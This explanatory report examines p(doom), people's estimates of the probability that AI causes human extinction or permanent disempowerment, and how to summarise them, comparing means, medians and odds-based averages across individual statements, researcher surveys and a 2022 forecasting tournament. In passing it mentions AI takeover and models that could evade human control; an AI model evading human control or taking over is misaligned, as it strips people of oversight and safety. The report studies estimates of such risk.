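# Do expert estimates of AI catastrophe fall into two clusters, and how should they be summarised?

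## What a p(doom) figure states and how a group of them can be summarised

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe. This usually means human extinction, though many people also count a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers, company leaders and forecasters have published figures from zero to above 99%. Journalists and policy analysts often reduce these to one number, usually an average. The average gives a fair idea of what an expert thinks if most experts hold a figure near it, but if they form a low group and a high group with few people in between, it may be a figure that almost nobody holds.

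### Origin and meaning of the term

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write the term p(doom), in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community (a loose network of people interested in reasoning, forecasting and the risks of AI). Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay hostile to the idea, traces the term to an inside joke among rationalists. Written uses from the following decade are hard to find. The term spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and prominent scientists began to warn the public about AI. By September 2026 it was common enough to appear in a general news explainer, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, which defines it as a best guess at the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.

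Some people credit the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known pessimists about AI, but he disowns it. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complains that people began trading p(doom) figures just as he had persuaded them to stop trading guesses about when advanced AI would arrive. He also objects that two people can state the same number and have wildly different models of what will happen. People who give similar figures therefore don't necessarily agree, which matters for any summary of those figures.

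A p(doom) figure is a degree of belief, or credence. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares a figure of 20% with the judgement that a sports team has a 20% chance of winning a match. Someone can make this judgement even if the two teams have never played each other. They should then be roughly indifferent to a bet that wins them £1 if the team loses and costs them £4 if it wins, because 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* points out that this interpretation doesn't work for an apocalypse, because nobody could collect on a bet about the end of humanity. A comparison with a known chance avoids this problem. Someone whose p(doom) is 20% finds doom about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 20 of the 100 balls are red.

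A measured frequency, unlike a p(doom) figure, is worked out from records of past cases. Cosmos Institute gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count, and using a wider class of events means choosing which class. AI-caused extinction could count as a new technology going wrong, a species-level catastrophe or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different number. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this "reference class problem" affects degrees of belief about one-off events as much as it affects frequencies.

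Cosmos Institute concludes that p(doom) cannot be tested, because neither humanity's survival nor its extinction would prove wrong someone who had said 30%. That is a serious objection to treating any one figure as a finding about the world. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10–20%, concedes much of it; Axios quotes him as saying that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". But we can still summarise what people believe. That four members of a panel of ten gave a figure above 50% is a count, and a second pollster can repeat the poll. The statement "40% of experts say 80%" therefore contains both a frequency (the 40%) and a credence (the 80%), which a careless writer can easily swap.

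The argument for asking for numbers is that people can describe their views in the same words and still disagree. According to AISafety.info, when an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she described herself as an optimist. Asked whether that meant 0%, she said it was more like 15%. Other people who call themselves optimists mean less than 1%.

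*Taboo P(doom)* takes "the probability that we are doomed" to usually mean the chance that catastrophe happens, which may depend on what people do in the meantime. The phrase could also mean the chance that catastrophe is already inevitable. Speakers also differ in the outcome, deadline and conditions they have in mind. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists meanings ranging from death within five to ten years to death shortly after the arrival of superintelligence.

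### Three distributions that share a name

People who say that opinion on AI risk is "spread out" or "split" may have any of three distributions in mind.

If a hundred researchers each give one probability of AI catastrophe, a plot of their answers shows how many people chose each figure. It peaks at common answers and has gaps at figures few people gave. Whether expert opinion falls into two clusters depends only on this distribution.

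**One expert's probabilities over outcomes.** A single person can divide 100% among possible futures, for instance 45% for a very good one, 40% for a mixed one, 10% for a bad one that humanity survives and 5% for extinction. If doom means extinction, this person's p(doom) is 5%, which doesn't show how the other 95% is divided. Other people see almost nothing between the extremes and would say 50% for a wonderful future and 50% for extinction. Their probabilities have two peaks, but if ten experts all thought this way, a plot of their p(doom) figures would show one spike at 50%, not two clusters. So a report that experts expect AI to go either very well or fatally does not show that they disagree with each other.

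Experts can be uncertain about their own figures, and few people can defend the difference between 12% and 14%. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* advises most people to state a range, which reflects this uncertainty and is still clearer than "probably not". Figures can also change a lot in a short time. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* appeared about a year after the same writer published a figure of 3.38%.

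An expert who is unsure what their figure should be can still give a single number. Suppose an expert plans to study the question for a year and thinks they are equally likely to end up at 10% or 50%. If their beliefs are consistent, their figure today is the average, 30%. A survey that asks ten such experts for one number will show a single spike at 30%, even though each of them expects to end up at either 10% or 50%.

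### The statistical terms

Take five people who give 1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The **mean** is the sum of the figures divided by their number:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The **mean** here is 65/5, or 13%. The **median** is the middle figure when all of them are listed in order, here 3%. With an even number of figures, it is by convention halfway between the middle two. The **mode** is the most common figure, here 1%. In a larger collection, any local peak is also called a mode, and a distribution with two separate peaks is bimodal.

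**Odds** compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 80% is odds of 4 (or 4:1), 50% is odds of 1, and 1% is odds of 1/99. The **log-odds** are the natural logarithm of the odds, which puts 50% at 0, 80% at about 1.4, 1% at about −4.6 and 0.1% at about −6.9. The scale spreads out differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 because it roughly doubles the odds.

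Averaging log-odds and converting back gives the **geometric mean of odds**. The same calculation without logarithms multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = O / (1 + O)

*Aggregating forecasts* gives an example in which Alice puts the chance of rain at 80% and Bob puts it at 99%, which are odds of 4 and 99. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 4 × 99, or about 19.9, which is a probability of 95.2%. The ordinary mean of the two probabilities is 89.5%. An estimate of exactly 0% has odds of zero, so it makes the combined result zero whatever the other estimates are, unless one of them is 100%, in which case the result is undefined. Anyone using this method on real p(doom) figures therefore has to decide how to treat answers of zero.

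A summary can also keep more than one number. A **credal set** is a set of probabilities that together represent an opinion. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a person who would bet on an event at 1:99 and against it at 1:9, but would take neither side at any odds in between. Those choices show only that the person's probability is somewhere from 1% to 10%, so the whole interval can represent their opinion. The essay raises the same difficulty for a reader who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and does not know whom to trust.

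A **mixture** lists several views, each with its own probability and weight, such as a view of 2% with weight 0.7 and a view of 60% with weight 0.3. Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, here 19.4%, but the list of views cannot be recovered from that number.

### Two panels with the same mean

The differences are easy to see in an invented panel of ten experts, six of whom put p(doom) at 1% and four at 80%. The panel is an extreme case, with two clusters and nothing between them, and real opinion may not look like this. People in the field do, however, recognise a gap this wide. *In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the term because it separates people who say less than 1% from people who say 80%. The essay assumes that anyone in the low group probably does not know the arguments, which many people with low figures would dispute.

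The mean of the example panel is (6 × 1% + 4 × 80%) / 10 = 326% / 10 = 32.6%.

The median is 1%, because the fifth and sixth figures in order are both 1%. It would still be 1% if the four experts at 80% raised their estimates to 99%.

The geometric mean of odds comes from averaging the log-odds, which are −4.595 for the low figure and 1.386 for the high figure. The weighted average is 0.6 × (−4.595) + 0.4 × 1.386 = −2.203, which converts to odds of about 0.11 and a probability of about 10%.

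Taking the geometric mean of the ten probabilities directly gives 5.8% for doom and 52.2% for no doom, which is inconsistent because the two add up to only 58%. Rescaling them to add up to 100% raises the figure for doom to about 10%, the same as the geometric mean of the odds.

Now take a comparison panel of ten experts who all say 32.6%.

| Summary | Example panel (six at 1%, four at 80%) | Comparison panel (ten at 32.6%) |
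|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Median | 1% | 32.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 10% | 32.6% |
| Modes | 1% and 80% | 32.6% |
| Experts within 30 points of the mean | none | all ten |

A reader given only the mean cannot tell these panels apart. In the comparison panel, every expert's estimate equals the mean. In the example panel, each estimate is either 31.6 or 47.4 points away from it, and the experts on both sides would say it does not describe their view.

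For each of the three summaries, some unanimous panel has the same value as the divided example panel. A panel of ten people who all say 1% has the same median, and a panel of ten who all say about 10% has the same geometric mean of odds. If only one number can be given, which of the three is best depends on what the reader wants it for.

Before choosing how to summarise real figures, a summariser needs to know who gave them and whether they came from interviews, a survey or a forecasting tournament. The next step is to check whether the figures are comparable, since a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 10% chance of losing control at some point are different claims. Only comparable figures can show whether opinion has one peak, two peaks or a single peak with a long tail. The answer may change with the scale, because log-odds spread out low probabilities that bunch together on an ordinary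 plot. Whether to report one number, a set of probabilities or a mixture of views depends on the shape of the distribution.

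## The published estimates: individuals, surveys and forecasting tournaments

Published p(doom) figures come from individuals' interviews and posts, from surveys that ask many researchers the same question, and from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The individual figures get most of the press coverage. In the latest large survey, about half of AI researchers answered below 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

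This report treats estimates from before 2025 as historical, because AI systems have changed so much since then that an older estimate mainly shows what someone believed at the time. Some of the best-known people on the usual lists of estimates have since changed theirs or stopped giving one.

### Individuals

Several of the newest figures followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he did not give a probability. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

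Within days, Hubinger's estimate had appeared in the press with some details changed or missing. The body of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives it correctly, but the bullet points at the top move the deadline several years earlier, to "this decade", and attribute the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" in general. The headline omits the words "more than".

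The same month, BBC Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton about a one-in-ten risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years. He said that this "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. In June 2024 he had given two figures in a Q&A with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. He put the risk above 50% based on his own reading of the arguments, and at 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Someone compiling a list of estimates could therefore place him on either side of 50%. The lower figure is also already partly an average of his view and other people's.

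Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half and compared it to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports both figures and notes that Palisade does not regard the interviewees as representative. Irving gave no timeframe in the interview. On X in October 2026, he made his figure conditional on someone building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

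Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a higher figure, a 70% risk of extinction within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Someone who expects regulation or a slowdown could accept that figure and still have a much lower p(doom).

Company leaders tend to be less exact about the outcome. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could cover much more than extinction. Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, gave 0–10% in July 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October 2025 only that the risk was big enough to take seriously, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in February 2024 that it was worth researching really carefully. Lists record both men as ">0%", which fits almost anyone who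 doesn't say exactly zero and can't be averaged with other figures.

Most of the well-known estimates near zero predate 2025. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave less than 0.01% in April 2024 and called the danger less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. The investor Marc Andreessen said 0% in June 2024. In December 2023, the software engineer Grady Booch compared the probability to that of all the oxygen in his room moving into a corner and suffocating him. More recently, in September 2026, the pseudonymous founder of the AI project 15.ai put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1% because he expects people to keep finding ways to intervene. A summary using only figures from 2025 onwards would therefore omit most of the near-zero estimates, even if the people who gave them still hold those views.

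Several high estimates date from 2025. In April, the physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90%, David Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor at the University of Toronto, gave 85%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave 70–80%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave 70% in September. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has given the highest estimates, from 99.9% to 99.999999% over the next hundred years.

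Lists of estimates usually put Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 95%, without a date. The title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim about what will happen if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. It doesn't give the probability that someone will.

The available estimates from two of the most cited researchers date from 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told an interviewer in July of that year that his estimate was around 20%. He based this partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a better than even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so some other factor must have lowered his estimate. In March 2026, according to International Business Times, he warned Canada's House of Commons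 about models that could evade human control, but he did not attach a probability to the warning.

In April 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published separate probabilities for different bad outcomes. The 50% usually quoted from him was his probability that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave an AI takeover only about 20%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This sounds more urgent than his 2023 statement, but it cannot be converted into a new probability.

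Anyone compiling these figures should check the original statements. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a range of about 5–50% in a LessWrong Q&A in May 2011, but it circulates with the date May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, former executive director of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, appears on lists at 10–90%. That entry comes from a 2022 essay in which he imagined that transformative AI arrives very soon, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90% in that case. He was describing how confident other people should be, so it would be a mistake to enter the midpoint as his own p(doom).

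The two ends of a range can also be based on different definitions. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave 5–50% in October 2026 and explained that the answer depends on the definition of doom. His upper figure covers all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal part, so averaging the two ends would combine answers to different questions.

Some people have changed their estimates a lot. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave more than 80% in December 2023, up from about 20% two years before. If a list pairs his old estimate with someone else's new one, part of the gap between them is due to the different dates.

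### Surveys of AI researchers

The main source of estimates from ordinary AI researchers, as opposed to famous ones, is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. In the general question on catastrophe, respondents estimate the probability that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The question has no deadline.

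AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the general question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the fullest press account.

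AI Impacts also asked about catastrophe in two other wordings. Pooling all three gives 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2%. In this pool 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Subtraction shows how the answers divide:

- 49% of researchers answered below 10%.
- 25% answered from 10% up to just under 25%.
- 26% answered 25% or more.

The mean of 18.2% falls in the middle band, along with about a quarter of the researchers' answers. Someone who reads that "AI researchers put the risk at 18%" would not guess that almost half of them gave less than 10%.

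These answers were about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. They predate all the AI events of 2025 and 2026, including the warnings of September 2026. Portfolio also repeats AI Impacts' caution that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

The 2023 round is no longer the latest, but more of its detail is public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey of 2,778 researchers from the same six venues. Grace and colleagues gave random groups different wordings of a question to see how much the wording changed the answers. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

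For the general wording, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports 1,321 answers with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The answers ran from 0% to 100%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points. No answer can be more than 16.2 points below the mean, so a spread that wide must come largely from answers far above it.

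A second mean cited from the same round, 14.4%, comes from a version of the question that limits the outcome to the next 100 years. The median for that version was also 5%. Both means are correct for their own question. However, the 14.4% from 2023 and the 18.3% from 2024 come from different questions, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the change in year alone.

On the general question itself, the median doubled between the two rounds while the mean rose by only 2.1 points. A median can double with little change in opinion if people answer in round numbers. Suppose 48 people in 100 answer 10% or more and the next few answers below that are all 5%, so the median is 5%. If three people then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.15 points. This may not fully explain the change between 2023 and 2024, but the jump in the median is weak evidence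 that researchers became twice as worried.

Grace and colleagues also found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Of the respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The split between optimists and pessimists is therefore a poor guide to how many respondents gave low or high estimates of catastrophe.

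In November 2026 Kauk put the general question to 241 large language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0% and their mean 10.2%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of that among the human researchers in 2023. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgements, since training data probably included published expert polls, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. The models' answers are no substitute for a survey of experts, and adding them to one would increase the number of answers near 10% without adding any experts.

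### People who work on existential risk

People who have chosen to work on the problem give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the mean was 34.1% and the median 25%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 points.

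Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half of the attendees answered between 14% and 50%, the most common range was 20–29%, and nine people, or 15%, gave 70% or more. The mean is close to the 32.6% mean of the invented example panel, in which six experts say 1% and four say 80%. But nobody on that panel gives an answer between 14% and 50%, as half of the real attendees did.

Some attendees explained what their number included. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind remained. The organisers noted that the attendees probably lean towards high estimates because they had already decided to work on existential risk.

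The average was higher still among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 50.5% before the event began, with the median answer in the 40–60% range. The organisers had adapted the general question that AI Impacts put to researchers, adding the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, and people chose a range instead of typing a number. The paper acknowledges that the audience was self-selected. The audience's average should not go into a summary of expert opinion, even though the two questions look almost the same.

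### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on shorter-term questions) exchanged arguments and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so its results are dated.

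In the forecasting tournament, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts, roughly eight times as high. Both medians are below the 5% that researchers gave AI Impacts a year later, but the tournament's question covered only extinction, while the AI Impacts question also included disempowerment.

Differences within the two groups were far larger than the gap between their medians. One calculation from the published answers combines the superforecasters with experts from all fields and leaves out seven people who answered exactly zero. The 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, nearly 400,000 times as high.

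A linear plot from 0% to 100% would hide most of that difference, because one in a million and one in a thousand would both appear at the left-hand edge. A log-odds plot would show them far apart, but it could not include the seven zeros.

### Other polls, including some without probabilities

In a November 2026 poll, the Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Respondents could decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are split over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe") summarises the answers. The highest estimates came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology, who put the risk at 60–80%. Others considered the risk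 low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and still others thought too little is known for anyone to make an estimate.

Omni gives a count for only one of these camps, the three professors, so the poll cannot show how many people are in each. A mean of the numerical answers would also cover fewer than 50 people, because it would leave out those who refused to estimate. Those who refused also hold a view about the question, and a summary can report them as a separate share.

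Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in another new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is probably the poll of 103 researchers that the online publication Cybernews carried out between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the Cybernews poll, says that almost 40% wanted to slow development down. The two reports are consistent if enough of the others wanted to stop it altogether.

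The Cybernews results in Playtech are shares of researchers who chose each verbal answer. For example, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. These shares don't give a p(doom), because a researcher who finds a major risk "very plausible" might put the chance of an actual catastrophe at 2% or at 60%.

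Questions about concern have the same limitation. Portfolio reports that in AI Impacts' 2024 round, 46% of researchers thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 83% thought so about the spread of false information. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. That is consistent with a median of 10%, because someone can take a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about a problem that already exists.

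Some studies give probabilities for a much milder catastrophe than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of these risks each had a more than 10% probability of causing a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide. With practical safety measures in place, the experts still put five risks above 10%, including inequality and unemployment. These figures belong in a discussion of serious harm from AI. Including them in a list of p(doom) estimates would make extinction look more likely only because the definition of doom had changed.

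### The main figures

The table puts individuals first, from low to high, and groups after them. "History" marks figures that people gave before 2025.

| Source | Date | People | Outcome and deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 (history) | 1 | AI wipes out humanity; no deadline | below 0.01% |
| Founder of 15.ai | September 2026 | 1 | extinction by 2100 | below 1% |
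| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 1 | extinction within a decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | 1 | extinction within a decade | above 10% |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 (history) | 1 | catastrophe | about 20% |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 1 | things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 (history) | 1 | future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | about 50% |
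| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | 1 | extinction, if someone builds superintelligence | about 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2025 | 1 | p(doom) | 70–80% |
| Max Tegmark | April 2025 | 1 | p(doom) | above 90% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | undated | 1 | p(doom) | above 95% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | undated | 1 | p(doom) within 100 years | 99.9% or more |
| AI Impacts, general question | December 2024 (history) | not given for this wording | extinction or severe disempowerment; no deadline | mean 18.3%, median 10% |
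| AI Impacts, three wordings together | December 2024 (history) | 1,489 | extinction or severe disempowerment | mean 18.2%; 51% gave at least 10%, 26% at least 25% |
| AI Impacts, general question | autumn 2023 (history) | 1,321 | extinction or severe disempowerment; no deadline | mean 16.2%, median 5%, standard deviation 23 points |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | mean 34.1%, median 25%, middle half 14–50% |
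| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 (history) | 88 | extinction by 2100 | median 0.38% |
| Tournament, AI experts | 2022 (history) | 29 | extinction by 2100 | median 3% |
| Svenska Dagbladet | November 2026 | 50 | extinction or comparable loss of control before 2050 | three people at 60–80%; others low, or no estimate |

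## Whether the estimates are comparable and who is missing from them

The people in the table above answered different questions, and journalists, pollsters and conference organisers chose them in different ways. Either difference can make the estimates of people who agree fall into two clusters, or hide two clusters that exist.

### Outcome, deadline and condition

Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50% and the chance of extinction at 20% could give either figure as their p(doom). Some definitions are broader still and could include a future in which billions of people are alive. In 2021, for example, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median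 of the 44 answers was 30%.

A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* compared the survey's answers with much lower ones from a conference poll, which covered only human extinction by 2100 caused by superintelligent AI. The commenter thought that chance, publicity that favoured lower estimates, and respondents' knowledge that the survey came from Bensinger might each have added a little to the gap as well.

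Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe show how much a definition can matter. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 0.01%, where the term meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. A different group of superforecasters put the chance of one by 2045 at 1%, where the term meant more than 10 million deaths. The second estimate is a hundred times the first, but the two don't conflict, because the second includes much smaller catastrophes.

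The deadline in a question matters most for people with low estimates. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI-caused extinction a median probability of 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The AI experts' medians for the same years were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. Comparing the experts' figure for 2100 with the superforecasters' figure for 2050 would make the eightfold difference for 2100 look like a hundredfold one.

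Experts who agree completely can still give estimates that fall into two clusters if some are asked for a conditional probability and others for an overall one. Suppose ten people all think there is a 10% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, a 60% chance that it causes a catastrophe if someone does, and no chance of an AI catastrophe otherwise. An interviewer asks five of them for the overall probability of an AI catastrophe this century and the other five for the probability if someone builds superintelligence. The first five say 6% (0.1 × 0.6), and the other five say 60%.

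The remedy is to record the outcome, deadline and condition beside every figure and to plot together only figures that match on all three. A figure for one outcome can sometimes still set a minimum for another. Extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time includes extinction by 2100, which includes extinction by 2050, so a person who gives 10% for extinction by 2050 must give at least 10% for the other two. A figure for the broadest outcome doesn't set a minimum for the narrower ones, so someone who gives 40% for it may agree entirely with someone who gives 1% for extinction by 2050.

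### What the wording changes

The 2023 AI Impacts survey allows a cleaner comparison, because Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to one of three question wordings. The three groups should have held similar views beforehand, so differences between their answers come from the wording or chance. Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth, broader question.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
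|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "extremely bad" long-run effects, assuming human-level AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Human extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than human extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher answers. The difference in means was 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large). The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general. Naming a cause probably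 made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The medians exaggerate the effect because so many people answer exactly 5% or 10%.

The mean was 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit, which could be chance. Perhaps most researchers who expect a catastrophe expect it within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the deadline. We can't tell which, because no researcher saw more than one of these wordings. All three wordings also combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't give a separate probability for each. AI Impacts considers this one of the survey's main weaknesses. It suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability, partly because some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind.

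The fourth question had a different format. Respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This assumption should raise the probability of catastrophe, since it rules out futures in which nobody builds such machines. Yet the mean for the extremely bad outcome was only 9%, little more than half the mean for the general wording.

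The median was still 5%, so the drop came mostly from the high answers. One researcher in ten gave a probability of 25% or more to an extremely bad outcome, while about a quarter gave answers that high to the extinction questions in the following year's survey. People may give less to the worst outcome when they have to divide the probability among several outcomes. The number of researchers in a "high cluster" depends heavily on which of these questions a summariser picks. A claim about two clusters would be more convincing if both appeared under every wording.

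Some researchers object to questions that mention extinction at all. In the *Scientific American* article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He added that some required respondents to assume a machine intelligence that not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

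The random comparison cannot settle this objection, because every wording includes extinction. It partly answers van Erven, since researchers gave higher figures when the question named loss of control as the mechanism. The fourth question gives Dietterich some support, since the mean was far lower when researchers weighed extinction alongside good outcomes. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. Comparing their answers with the other half's would test part of the objection.

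### Percentages and odds

The tournament's organisers found a much larger effect when they tested the public. They asked 912 college graduates for the percentage probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, they first gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then asked for extinction risk in the form "1 in X".

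The median estimate for extinction from all causes fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. In both cases, the second answer was more than half a million times smaller than the first. Some accounts mistakenly give 1 in 30 million as the figure for extinction from all causes.

The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so the test can't show which change caused the drop. A better experiment would also present rare events as percentages and common events as odds. Part of the problem may be that members of the public have no settled answer. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes two polls by a researcher named Greenberg, each of more than 200 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The medians were 1% and 0.00001%, even though he used the same wording both times.

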